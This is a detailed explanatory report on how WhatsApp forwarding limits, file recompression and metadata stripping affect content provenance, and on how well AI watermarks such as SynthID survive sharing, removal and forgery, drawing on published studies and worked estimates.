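A 70% drop is large, and WhatsApp's researchers can observe the whole service, which gives them data an outside sample could not easily match. But the figure covers only messages tagged as highly forwarded. It does not measure how many people saw a rumor, because a forward to one person and a forward to a group of 200 each count once. It also does not distinguish false messages from the rest. If people stopped forwarding greetings but still made the extra effort to forward an alarming story, highly forwarded messages could fall by 70% while rumors fell by much less.

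The figure also excludes re-uploaded copies, which have no tag, so some of the drop could be content that kept circulating with its forward count reset. WhatsApp was describing the first months of the pandemic and did not say whether the effect lasted.

Mozilla asked WhatsApp how it judges whether its measures disrupt disinformation campaigns. WhatsApp replied that its features work together and that studying them in isolation would miss their full effect. It also declined Mozilla's request for an extra "pause and reflect" step during elections, arguing that this would mostly hinder harmless messages and that country-specific rules would miss voters abroad. The argument about harmless messages is reasonable for any measure that ignores content, but it is also a reason to collect figures on false messages specifically. Fact-checkers could estimate these by comparing donated chats from before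 and after a change.

### Do limits push people to re-upload?

A forwarding limit gives people a reason to save a file and send it as a new message. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users can easily get around the limits this way.

Melo's thesis analyzes 10 million messages from such groups during the 2022 presidential election campaign. About two thirds of the videos and nearly half of the images had a forwarding tag. Melo grouped identical and near-identical files and picked out 136,924 that had received the "Forwarded many times" tag at least once. People shared these files 1,037,113 times, and 59% of those shares (612,855) lacked the tag.

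That 59% doesn't measure how often people evade the limit, because a copy two hops from its author correctly lacks the tag even if another copy has traveled ten. Better evidence comes from what Melo calls clones, copies of the same file that clients uploaded separately and stored at different addresses. Many viral files had more than one clone, and some had hundreds. Of the files shared over 100 times, 14% never received the tag. Images lacked it more often than audio, perhaps because people can easily save a picture or find it again on the web.

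Re-uploading is common, at least in Brazilian political groups. No study appears to have compared how often people re-uploaded before and after a forwarding limit took effect, so it is unknown whether the limits made it more common. People also re-upload for reasons unrelated to the limits. They may find the same picture on another site, want to crop it or add a caption, or want to hide where they got it.

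If forwarding limits encourage re-uploading, they make provenance harder to preserve. Re-uploading a file erases its hop count, and the client processes the file again before sending it, which may damage other marks.

### More time, longer chains and a small provenance record

MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) said the one-chat limit was meant to give the truth a chance to catch up. The extra time helps with checks that somebody has to prepare after a rumor appears, such as a fact-check or a new entry in a fingerprint database. It does little for a manifest or watermark, which is already in the file.

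Melo's thesis tested the idea by adding a fourth state for people who have seen a fact-check and will no longer spread the rumor. Even when the chance of recovering in each round was a hundredth of the rumor's α, the rumor did not reach everyone. When the two were equal, the rumor stopped quickly. These results are optimistic because the model assumes that a correction reaches people at a steady rate and always works. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposed labeling known fakes and restricting their forwarding, but cautioned that such measures "can only help to a certain degree".

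The usefulness of the delay also depends on the network. The two-week delay in the Indonesian simulation is enough time to investigate a claim, but the 200-minute delay in the Indian simulation would rarely be enough to publish a fact-check, let alone get it to the people who had seen the rumor.

Slower spread can also mean longer forwarding chains, which are a problem for provenance marks that degrade with each forward. If each chat passes a rumor to five new chats on average (R = 5), the rumor reaches 1,000 chats in its fifth round. If a limit lowers R to 2, reaching that many takes nine rounds, so a watermark or manifest has to survive more forwards. A limit that lowers R below 1 avoids this problem because the rumor dies out before it spreads that far.

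The hop count is a simple record of a message's provenance. The recipient's client turns it into a visible tag without the company reading anything, so WhatsApp already sends a form of provenance through end-to-end encryption to billions of people. The count is stored in the encrypted message rather than the picture file, so it survives if the client re-encodes the picture. An app could send a manifest the same way.

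The forward count provides little information about provenance, though. A recipient can infer from it that the sender probably didn't write the message, but not who did, when, or with what tools. Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* reports a UK survey of 2,000 people, few of whom understood the tags. WABetaInfo describes a plain counter that, unlike a C2PA manifest, has no signature from an outside party, so a modified client could presumably send a false number. Because re-uploading is so easy, a missing tag is weak evidence that a message is personal.

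WhatsApp passes on more information when the source is public. If someone forwards a post from a Channel, WhatsApp's one-way broadcast feature, the app marks the copy as coming from that Channel and includes a link back to it. Recipients in an encrypted chat can then follow the link to the original post. They can't do this with a picture forwarded from a private group, because WhatsApp withholds the source to protect the person who first shared it. A provenance label that named a photographer or a device would raise the same concern.

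## What happens to a file's provenance record when it is sent in a chat?

When someone sends an ordinary photo on WhatsApp, the recipient gets a smaller, recompressed copy without most of the original's metadata. A C2PA manifest in the original would almost certainly be missing or invalid in that copy. Encryption is not the cause, because the sender's phone makes the copy before encrypting it.

### From the gallery to the chat

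Take the woman in the earlier example, who photographs a flooded street and sends the picture to her brother. Suppose her phone produces a JPEG of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, a common size. She picks it from her gallery and taps "send". The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The client opens the picture and lets her crop it or add a caption.
2. It shrinks the picture.
3. It compresses the result into a new JPEG file.
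4. It copies a few metadata fields into the new file and leaves out the rest.
5. It encrypts the new file and uploads it.
6. Her brother's client downloads the file, checks it, decrypts it and saves it under a new name.

WhatsApp's white paper covers only the last two steps. Most of the evidence for the others comes from image forensics, where researchers try to work out which apps a picture has passed through. In *Multimedia Distribution Process Tracking for Android and iOS*, Jeon, Heo and colleagues (2023) tested the 2020 versions of 13 messaging and social apps. WhatsApp reduced photos of this size to 1,600 × 1,200 pixels, cutting the pixel count by 84%.

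*Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (Bertini, Sharma and Montesi, 2020) compared photos before and after they were sent through 13 platforms. On WhatsApp and Telegram, every file came out with a different hash and different pixels. Large photos lost about 94% of their file size on WhatsApp and 96% on Telegram. Photos of only 640 × 480 pixels still lost about 70%, so both apps compress pictures even when they are well within the apps' limits. A few descriptive fields and camera settings survived, but the GPS location usually did not.

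WhatsApp also renamed each file with its download date. A flood photo taken in 2019 and downloaded today may therefore have today's date in its file name and no record of its real date.

These tests are old. The file names in the study by Bertini and colleagues date from 2016 and 2017, and WhatsApp may have changed its settings since then.

WhatsApp does not explain in the white paper where the shrinking and stripping happen. They can't happen on its servers, because the brother's client would reject a file that had changed on the way. That leaves the two phones, and the sender's is more likely, because shrinking a picture there reduces the data uploaded.

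Document mode, in which the sender attaches a photo as a file instead of picking it from the gallery, provides stronger evidence. According to *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata*, a guide from Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab, a photo sent this way keeps its metadata, while the same photo sent from the gallery loses most of it. WhatsApp encrypts both in the same way, so the difference must come from what the client does to the file before encrypting it.

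Services without end-to-end encryption also alter files. Bertini and colleagues tested 13 platforms and found that 11 altered every photo, including public platforms such as LinkedIn and Pinterest. Only Flickr and Google+ returned identical files. Conversely, Jeon and colleagues found that Wickr Me, an encrypted messenger, sent videos from Android phones without modifying them.

### Why the hash fails even if the manifest stays

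Even if WhatsApp's client copied the manifest into the new file, the manifest would fail its check, because its hard binding is a hash of the old file.

Re-encoding changes the numbers that represent the picture. A JPEG encoder splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mix of patterns, from flat color to fine stripes. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Larger steps make a smaller file but lose more detail.

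If one pattern has a strength of 37 and the camera uses a step of 5, the camera stores 7 (37 ÷ 5 = 7.4), which decodes to 35. If the messaging client then re-encodes the picture with a step of 8, it stores 4 (35 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.4), which decodes to 32. Nobody looking at the picture would notice, but the stored number is different and so is the hash. Shrinking the picture changes even more, because the client recalculates every pixel.

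C2PA lets a signer leave some parts of a file out of the hash. The manifest is one of them, since it can't contain a hash of itself. But C2PA's implementation guidance warns developers of video software against excluding anything that could alter what people see or hear, so exclusions can't keep the hash valid after a file is re-encoded.

A client could instead add a second manifest, recording that it had resized the picture and listing the original as its source. The new hash would match the resized file. However, the brother never receives the original, so he could not check the camera's hash and would have to trust the client's statement that the small picture came from the large one. Signing also takes some work, and an app that signed every photo sent would do it billions of times. C2PA recommends creating manifests as infrequently as possible, at significant moments such as capture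 or export.

### Does each forward do more damage?

WhatsApp does not seem to compress a picture again each time it is forwarded, which would leave people at the end of a long chain with the worst copies. According to its privacy policy, when a user forwards media, WhatsApp temporarily keeps the encrypted file on its servers to make further forwards more efficient.

Researchers quoted in The Wire, an Indian news site, say that when someone forwards an attachment, WhatsApp checks whether a file with the same hash is already on its server. If so, it sends that copy and the phone uploads nothing. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review also describes WhatsApp serving popular files to new users without a fresh upload. Melo's work on Brazilian groups fits this account. Melo could identify separately uploaded copies of a file by their different storage addresses, which suggests that ordinary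 forwards share one address.

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare a picture's hash after one forward and after ten. It is also unclear what happens when somebody forwards an old picture that WhatsApp has deleted from its servers. The client would have to upload it again, but might not recompress it.

If forwards do reuse the stored copy, the damage depends on how many times people re-upload the picture, not on how many times they forward it. Suppose that a mark survives each round of compression with probability *s*, independently of the other rounds, and that people along the chain re-upload the picture *r* times:

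P(mark survives) = s^(1 + r)

If *s* is 90%, the mark has a 90% chance of surviving a chain of ten ordinary forwards. Two re-uploads along the way would lower that chance to about 73%. The earlier figure of 35% assumed that every forward put the mark at risk. The lower risk from forwarding helps watermarks, which may survive compression, but not manifests, because the first send already breaks their hard binding.

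The hop count is therefore a poor guide to a picture's condition. A photo tagged "Forwarded many times" may have been compressed only once, and an untagged one may be the fifth re-upload of a screenshot.

A re-upload through the same app may also do less harm than the first send. In the JPEG example, encoding the value 32 again with a step of 8 gives 4, as before. Moving between apps does more harm, because each has its own size limits and step sizes. A picture that WhatsApp has reduced to 1,600 pixels across will shrink again if someone sends it on Telegram, whose default in the tests was 1,280. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) lists both apps among the platforms that always recompress images.

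### Videos, documents and other ways to send a file

The table's size results come from Jeon and colleagues, its hash results from Bertini and colleagues, and its document-mode results from Citizen Evidence Lab. The test photos were 4,032 × 3,024 pixels and the videos 1,920 × 1,080. None of these sources covers Apple's iMessage.

| What the sender did | WhatsApp | Telegram | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
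| Sent a photo normally | 1,600 × 1,200, hash changed | 1,280 × 960, hash changed | 1,536 × 1,152 from an iPhone, full size from Android |
| Chose "original" quality | No such option in 2020 | Full size | No such option in 2020 |
| Sent a photo as a document | Metadata kept, no compression | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sent a video from an iPhone | 848 × 480 | 240p to 1080p, as chosen | 568 × 320 |
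| Sent a video from Android | Format close to the original | Four quality levels | 1,280 × 720 |

Jeon and colleagues recorded each file's size and format but not its hash, so a "full size" file may still have been changed. For example, Signal may have recompressed the Android photos without shrinking them.

WhatsApp has since added an HD setting that sends photos at higher resolution, but the hard binding will still fail unless the client passes on the original bytes.

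None of these tests used files with C2PA manifests, and there seems to be no published test of manifests in the main messaging apps. Wersényi and Koech's 2026 review, *Content Credentials*, found few experimental results of any kind on C2PA. Even without tests, it is fairly clear that a manifest would not remain valid for a photo sent normally on WhatsApp or Telegram, because the apps change the pixels. Tests would be more useful where the file might arrive intact, as with Telegram's "original" setting or WhatsApp videos from Android phones.

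On WhatsApp, a provenance record has the best chance of surviving if the file is sent in document mode. If the client sends the file unchanged, the manifest and its hash should both still be valid when the recipient opens it. But the sender has to know about the option, and on an iPhone she first has to save the picture as a file. According to Citizen Evidence Lab, the recipient also sees no thumbnail in the chat. People are unlikely to do this for a meme or a rumor, so document mode mainly helps when two people have agreed to exchange evidence.

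The messaging client records voice notes itself, so they have no earlier manifest to lose and will have one only if the client creates it. If someone plays a cloned voice into the phone's microphone, an app could still truthfully sign the new recording as captured on that phone.

A screenshot, as noted earlier, loses the manifest on every app.

Jeon and colleagues also sent videos through KakaoTalk, a South Korean messenger, or Facebook Messenger, and then sent the results through one of the other apps. When an iPhone video that KakaoTalk had reduced to 720 × 404 was sent through WhatsApp, it stayed that size, but WhatsApp replaced the video's format details with its own. Signal reduced the same KakaoTalk version to 480 × 268.

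On Android, by contrast, videos from Facebook Messenger kept their full size and Messenger's encoder tag after passing through eight other apps, including WhatsApp and Telegram. Those apps may have left videos unchanged if they were already within the apps' limits. If so, a manifest could sometimes survive a transfer between apps, as long as the first app had preserved it.

Many pictures will have no manifest before they are sent. IPTC's Metawatch project checks images it collects from the web for manifests, and IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports finding one in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in July 2026, up from 0.09% in May. The count doesn't show whether the other images never had a manifest or lost it before IPTC fetched them.

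### Why apps remove metadata

One reason for making a new file is to reduce data costs. Bertini and colleagues measured a 94% reduction in file size on WhatsApp, which would shrink a 5-megabyte photo to about 0.3 megabytes. If 100 members of a group download it, they use about 32 megabytes in total instead of 500, which matters to people who pay for data by the megabyte. Manifests make files larger, and Wersényi and Koech warn that manifests can become very large after many edits. C2PA permits compressed manifests, or a link to a copy stored elsewhere.

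Apps drop the GPS coordinates for privacy, since removing them saves only a few bytes. A phone may record where and when it took a picture, along with details of the device, and Citizen Evidence Lab warns that together these can identify the photographer. A woman who has left an abusive partner might send her sister a picture of her child, taken at her new home. If the location is still in the file, anyone who later receives it can find the address.

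Forwarding makes this worse, because the sender chooses only the first recipients. An activist who films a police beating may trust the 20 people in one group, but the video may reach hundreds of other groups, and some of their members may work for the police. Metadata in the file could reveal who first shared it, which WhatsApp otherwise withholds.

A manifest can be riskier than ordinary metadata. A photographer can plausibly deny that ordinary metadata is accurate because anyone can edit it, but a signed record is harder to deny. A manifest may also include a thumbnail of the picture from when the camera signed it. If the sender cropped out a bystander's face and the app kept the old manifest, the face could still be visible in the thumbnail. C2PA lets signers use pseudonyms and later editors redact sensitive details, but the sender would have to know the details were there, or the app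 would have to remove them automatically.

Removing metadata doesn't make a picture anonymous, though. Every camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint pattern of noise in its pictures. Bertini and colleagues took 8,400 photos with six phones and found that they could use this pattern to match pictures to phones even after compression by any of the 13 platforms. The method needs other pictures from the same phone for comparison. Police can get these by seizing the phone or finding a suspect's social media account, but a stranger in a group chat is unlikely to have them, whereas the same stranger could read GPS coordinates left in the file with a few taps.

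The privacy argument is much weaker for AI-generated images. They have no camera location to expose, and the part of the manifest that matters most for a label is a standard code meaning that a trained model made the image. In tests by Bertini and colleagues, WhatsApp and Telegram copied some metadata fields and dropped others. The apps could also copy the code for AI-generated media, although it would be easy to fake without its signature.

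### What investigators need

Human rights investigators want the information that apps remove. Without a date and location, they have to work out where a video was filmed by matching buildings, signs and hills against maps and satellite images, which can take a long time. Citizen Evidence Lab therefore asks investigators to teach their contacts to use document mode. It also tells them to make sure each contact understands the risks and agrees to share the information, and suggests turning on location recording only when it is needed.

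WhatsApp already offers both options and defaults to the more private one. This is sensible for evidence that a witness deliberately sends to an investigator. It doesn't help with a video that reaches the investigator through a chain of forwards, because whoever first shared it from the gallery removed the metadata for every later recipient.

Even a file that keeps its valid signature can carry a false location. Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, altered the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its signature. The phone leaves the location out of the hash so that people can redact it later, but this also lets someone replace it with a false one. An investigator who saw a valid signature might reasonably assume that it covered the location. Golaszewski proposes handling redaction with additional signatures, so that people could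 remove the location without leaving it open to forgery.

The result of a check also depends on the software used. Golaszewski ran the same images through several widely used validators, and some images passed in one and failed in another. The tools also gave conflicting results about whether AI had generated a picture. Two investigators using different tools could reach opposite conclusions about the same intact file.

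## Do invisible watermarks survive sending and forwarding?

A watermark is more likely than a manifest to survive repeated forwarding because it is part of the picture itself, which WhatsApp keeps when it shrinks the file and drops the metadata. In Google's own tests, routine editing and compression almost never erased its SynthID watermark from still images. A surviving watermark helps only if the recipient has software that can read it. Video, voice notes and text raise separate problems.

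### How a learned watermark works

Engineers used to write the rules for hiding a watermark by hand. Most newer systems use two neural networks trained together, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that scores how strongly a picture appears to contain one. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Google applies to all its AI-generated images. The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with all its image generators, and other companies can add it without changing their models.

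In training, software marks a picture, damages the copy (by cropping or compressing it, for example), and passes the result to the decoder. It does the same with pictures that have no mark. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors. Slightly simplified, the goal is to find the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimize this average over many pictures *x* and many kinds of damage *τ*:

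average of [ misses by g on τ(f(x)) + false alarms by g on τ(x) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and *ε* is the largest difference the developers will accept. Because training includes the damage, the encoder learns to place its signal where it tends to survive. The mark may still fail against damage that training did not include.

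A watermark can survive re-encoding that breaks a hash because its decoder combines faint evidence from the whole picture. Re-encoding shifts the pixel values slightly, as in the earlier JPEG example, and the decoder can tolerate such shifts.

The developers also choose a threshold, and the decoder reports a mark when the score is above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more marks. Gowal and colleagues set theirs so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm, averaged over the harshest versions of their tests. They used the same threshold throughout and criticize studies that pick a new one for each kind of damage. A company that runs a detector has to choose one threshold without knowing what has happened to the file.

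A watermark's payload is the short message it can hold. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel picture. That is enough to identify the company that made the picture or to point to a stored manifest, but far too little to hold the manifest itself.

### Visibility, capacity and robustness

Developers have to trade these three qualities against one another. A stronger signal survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer payload is harder to recover intact. StegaStamp, an older academic watermark, survived the harshest noise and compression tests almost perfectly. But in the same study, people who looked for flaws in the pictures found more with StegaStamp than with any other watermark tested.

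While developing SynthID, Google's team tested whether its watermark was invisible by viewing marked and unmarked copies side by side and trying to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some pictures leave little room to hide a watermark. Gowal and colleagues give logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images as examples, and note that a company can choose not to mark them. This could be a problem in chats, since images dominated by text made up over 40% of the pictures sent to the Indian tipline in 2019. A fake government circular in black type on a white page is probably close to the worst case. The robustness tests used photographs, so the high detection rates below may not apply to such images.

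### Detection after compression, resizing and cropping

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common alterations to them. They ran the same tests on several other watermarks, including two open-source ones from Meta, Watermark Anything (32 bits) and VideoSeal 1.0 (256 bits). The table gives the share of marked photographs that each decoder detected when every alteration was at its harshest setting.

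| Type of alteration | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | VideoSeal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.38% | 99.98% |
| Spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 52% |
| Color changes | 100% | 84.00% | about 99.7% |
| Text or logos on top | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |
| Several alterations combined | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31% |
| All 30 alterations | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 77% |

At randomly chosen strengths, which are closer to everyday use, the overall rates were 99.98% for SynthID-O, 90.62% for Watermark Anything and about 89% for VideoSeal.

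The study reports rates by category and has no separate figures for JPEG compression, resizing, cropping or screenshots. Compression presumably counts as a quality change and cropping as a spatial one. If so, compression alone has little effect on any of the three watermarks, but cropping is a serious problem for Meta's. Someone who forwards a picture without editing it would usually pass on a readable watermark, even with the free tools. Taking a screenshot resizes the picture, may crop it, and saves it again, so the "combined" row is probably the best guide for screenshots.

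Google ran these tests on its own product, using alterations that it chose and presumably trained SynthID to withstand. VideoSeal is designed mainly for video. The gap between SynthID and the others might therefore be smaller in an outside test.

Nor did Gowal and colleagues send pictures through a messaging app. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from the company behind the messaging app WeChat, argue for measuring a mark's durability along the routes that files really travel:

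durability = P(mark readable after the journey | mark readable before it)

In the 2020 tests described earlier, WhatsApp reduced large photos to 1,600 × 1,200 pixels, still about seven times as many pixels as Google's test pictures had. A SynthID mark should therefore probably remain readable in most photographs after one ordinary send, unless WhatsApp's compression is harsher than anything Google tried.

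Re-uploads matter more than forwards, since ordinary forwarding seems to reuse the same stored file. If every upload did as much damage as the harshest combined alterations, a SynthID mark would have a 94% chance of surviving the first send and two re-uploads (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), compared with about 18% for Watermark Anything. Real uploads probably do less damage.

The payload is more fragile than the mark. Under the harshest combined alterations, the decoder detected 98% of SynthID-O marks but read only 89.5% of the payload bits correctly, or about 14 errors in 136 bits. One wrong bit in an identification number could lead to the wrong manifest or to none. A company that wants the number to lead reliably to the right manifest has to use some of the payload bits for error correction, which leaves fewer for the number.

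### Video

Messaging apps compress video heavily. WhatsApp cut iPhone videos to 848 × 480 pixels in the 2020 tests, and video formats also save space by storing many frames only as changes from their neighbors. But a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so a detector can combine weak evidence from many of them. Google watermarks video as well as still images, but Gowal and colleagues report detection rates only for stills.

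Many deceptive videos are only partly synthetic, such as the clips from India's 2024 election that paired real footage with synthetic audio. Such videos would have a watermark only in the soundtrack, and only if the voice generator had added one. Google's web checker accounts for this by showing which segments of a video or recording contain a watermark.

Invisible watermarks often disappear when someone uses AI to turn a still image into a video. In a benchmark that Jia and colleagues summarize, the best of nine image watermarks was detectable in only 39.6% of such videos. If the video generator adds its own watermark, that can replace the lost one.

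### Voice notes

SynthID puts its audio watermark in the frequency components of the sound. Any inaudible watermark is hard to preserve in voice notes, because messaging apps compress them with speech codecs, such as Opus, that discard detail listeners are unlikely to miss. The watermark survives only if it is in the part of the sound that the codec keeps. Developers can train the watermark encoder for this, much as they train image watermarks to survive JPEG compression.

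Whether the watermark survives also depends on how the synthetic voice gets into the chat. If someone attaches the generator's audio file, the watermark may face only one round of compression, or none. If they play the voice aloud and record it as a voice note, the watermark has to survive a loudspeaker, room noise, a microphone and then the codec.

### Short text

Forwarding does not damage a text watermark, because the client passes on the same characters, but short messages contain too little text to hold a reliable signal. SynthID's text watermark slightly changes how likely a model is to choose each word, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. techyes (2024), a technology news site, reported Google's claim that the watermark works on passages as short as three sentences, but also that it works less well on short, rewritten or translated text and on answers to factual questions.

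A simplified scheme shows why length matters. Suppose the watermark favors half of all possible words at each step. Unmarked text contains a favored word 50% of the time, and marked text 60% of the time (an invented figure). In a message of *n* words, the marked text has 0.1*n* extra favored words on average, while chance alone shifts the count by about 0.5√*n*:

signal ÷ noise = 0.1n ÷ 0.5√n = 0.2√n

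To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the detector can flag only messages with a ratio above about 3.1. Marked messages of 25 words have an average ratio of 1, so the detector would catch fewer than 2% of them. It would still miss about half of marked messages of 240 words.

Translation removes this kind of mark because it replaces every word. People sent the most popular text rumor to the Indian tipline in five languages.

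AI companies are adding watermarks to text. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic has announced that all future Claude models will mark both text and images. The site describes another method, which hides invisible characters between words. These characters could survive forwarding and copying, even in a short message, but retyping the message would remove them.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

Watermarks vary widely in how well they survive regeneration, in which a second AI model redraws the picture with the same content. In the benchmark that Jia and colleagues summarize, detection after regeneration ranged from 11.3% for the weakest watermark to 99.8% for the strongest. That benchmark did not include Meta's Watermark Anything, but in a separate study its detection rate was 96–98% after common alterations and 56–63% after a similar kind of redrawing. Someone who sharpens or restyles a picture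 with an AI app before sharing it may regenerate it and erase the watermark without knowing it was there.

SynthID was not part of the shared benchmark either. Gowal and colleagues made it withstand readily available but weak regeneration models. They concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources. Internet users have built tools that they say remove SynthID, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Google said that no such bypass works, as Ars Technica reported in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. Outsiders can now test both claims because Google has since opened its checker to the public.

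Forgery means adding an AI watermark to a picture that AI did not make. A forged mark could lead people to dismiss a real photograph of police violence. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of AI image watermarks, which found that a single marked picture could be enough to remove or imitate the mark without the secret keys. Google tries to prevent copying by making each watermark depend on the picture it marks. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a mark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of the generated image.

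### How often would an alert be right?

Even a good detector can raise many false alarms if few pictures are marked. Let *π* be the share of pictures with a mark, *D* the share of those that the software detects, and *F* the false-positive rate. Then:

share of alerts that are correct = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an app checks 100,000 pictures and detects 95% of the marked ones:

| Pictures with a mark | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
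|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Lowering the false-positive rate therefore matters more here than improving detection by a few points. Increasing detection from 95% to 100% in the second row would raise the share of correct alerts to only about 50%. The third row may be realistic for some groups, because under 1% of the viral items in the Indian villages in 2023 involved AI.

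Google has not published the false-positive rate of its public checker. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site's FAQ describes false positives as very rare. Google set the rate at 0.1% in its study to make a fair comparison, and the public tool may use a lower rate. A messaging app would need a lower rate, because 0.1% would falsely flag about a million of every billion unmarked pictures.

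If the software wrongly flags a genuine news photograph, it will probably flag every identical copy, so everyone who receives the forwarded photograph will get the same false warning. The app's maker would then need some way to correct the error.

### Why a public detector is hard to secure

A messaging client with a watermark decoder on the phone could check pictures without revealing them to anyone. But Google does not publish SynthID's image decoder. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies keep such tools private. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which created SynthID.

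The public key used to check a digital signature can be published safely because it doesn't help anyone forge a signature, which requires the signer's secret key. Current watermarks don't separate checking from marking in this way. The decoder contains information about what the mark looks like, and someone with unlimited use of it can test whether an attempt to erase or fake the mark has succeeded.

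Fairoze and colleagues found no existing watermark that survives ordinary changes, resists forgery and is safe for anyone to check, so they designed two of their own.

The first hides a signature in the picture's pixels. Each color value is a number from 0 to 255, and changing it by one is invisible. The software computes a hash that ignores the last bit of every value, signs the hash, and stores the signature in those last bits. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge it. But even slight recompression scrambles the last bits, so the signature would fail on WhatsApp for the same reason as a manifest.

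The second design adds robustness in four steps:

1. Software computes a fingerprint of the picture that stays about the same after compression or cropping.
2. The signer signs that fingerprint with a secret key.
3. An encoder hides the fingerprint and the signature in the picture as a watermark.
4. The checker reads both, verifies the signature, and compares the stored fingerprint with a fresh one from the picture it received.

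| Method | Survives ordinary changes | Resists forgery | Safe for anyone to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current industry watermarks | Yes | No guarantee | No |
| Signature in the last bits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signed fingerprint in a watermark | Yes | Only if nobody can fake a fingerprint match | Yes |

Fairoze and colleagues prove that the second design works if its components do. The fingerprint is the weak component, because attackers can make a different picture match it, and a forgery could then carry a valid mark. The better fingerprinting models were somewhat harder to fool, so future ones may solve the problem. Size is also an obstacle, because a common type of digital signature takes up 512 bits, nearly four times SynthID-O's whole payload, even without the fingerprint.

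Even a working version would not stop deliberate removal, since it is designed to survive only accidental changes. That may be acceptable in a messaging app, because a determined deceiver can already use a generator that adds no mark, and a public decoder would give him little new help in hiding AI use. The decoder would mainly help people who receive pictures from honest or careless sharers. Forgery is a greater danger than removal. Releasing a decoder could also weaken watermarks elsewhere, since Gowal and colleagues warn that an open model makes similar private ones easier to attack.

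For now, Google runs the detector on its own servers. In October 2026 it opened a website where anyone who signs in can upload a picture, video or recording. Rijo reports that the site has daily limits, bans bulk checks by software, deletes uploads after returning a result, and keeps a short signature of each file for 24 hours. These limits make it harder to use the site for attacks, but also rule out automatic checks of every picture in a chat. A recipient has to save the suspicious picture, leave the encrypted app and give Google a copy. Google counted about a million checks a day across its tools, far below the traffic on a messaging service used by billions.

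### Who adds a watermark

Until 2026 a SynthID mark on an image nearly always meant that a Google tool had made or edited it. In May 2026 OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs joined Nvidia in adopting the system, according to PPC Land. By then Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos, up from 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier. OpenAI marks output from ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex, according to EBU, and runs its own checker. OpenAI also uses C2PA manifests, reasoning that a manifest holds more detail while a watermark can survive a screenshot (InfoQ, 2026).

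Apple followed in October with iOS 27.2. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) describes which pictures get the mark. Image Playground, Apple's image generator, marks everything it makes. The Photos app marks real photographs when a user extends the scene beyond its original edges or changes the viewpoint. Large changes made with the Clean Up tool, which removes unwanted objects, also trigger a mark, but small retouches do not. In a Swedish help page, *Skapa originalbilder med Image Playground på datorn*, Apple promises the mark only for "most" such images.

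A SynthID mark therefore no longer implies that a picture is fake. If the woman with the flooded street uses AI to extend her photograph to fit more of the road, the result contains the same kind of mark as an AI-generated picture of a flood. Google's checker cannot tell the two apart, and a recipient could easily take "AI" to mean "fake".

Google, Apple and Kakao make both AI tools and messaging apps, so each could in principle build the checker into its own app. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is not among the announced adopters. It has published its own watermarks, but Gowal and colleagues knew of no public Meta checker in October 2025.

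The public checker does not cover every company that has adopted the watermark. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it covered Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao at launch, with Apple to follow. ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning, was not on the list, although cloned voices are one of the likelier forms of AI rumor.

### Generators that leave no mark

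Many public AI models add no watermark, as Ars Technica noted when OpenAI joined. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to bring into the system. Their developers can supply a watermark, but Jia and colleagues point out that users can run a model without the component that adds it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that company rules and usage logs don't cover a model running on a private computer. Some open models now run on consumer devices, so avoiding the watermark no longer takes expensive equipment.

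This limits what better watermarks can achieve. Suppose 60% of AI-made rumors come from tools that add a readable mark (an invented figure) and 98% of the marks survive. A perfect checker would then identify about 59% of AI-made rumors. If AI was used in a fifth of false items, the top of the earlier estimate for India, that would be about 12% of all false items. Making the mark indestructible would raise the 12% by less than one percentage point, while getting more AI tools to add the mark could raise it by several.

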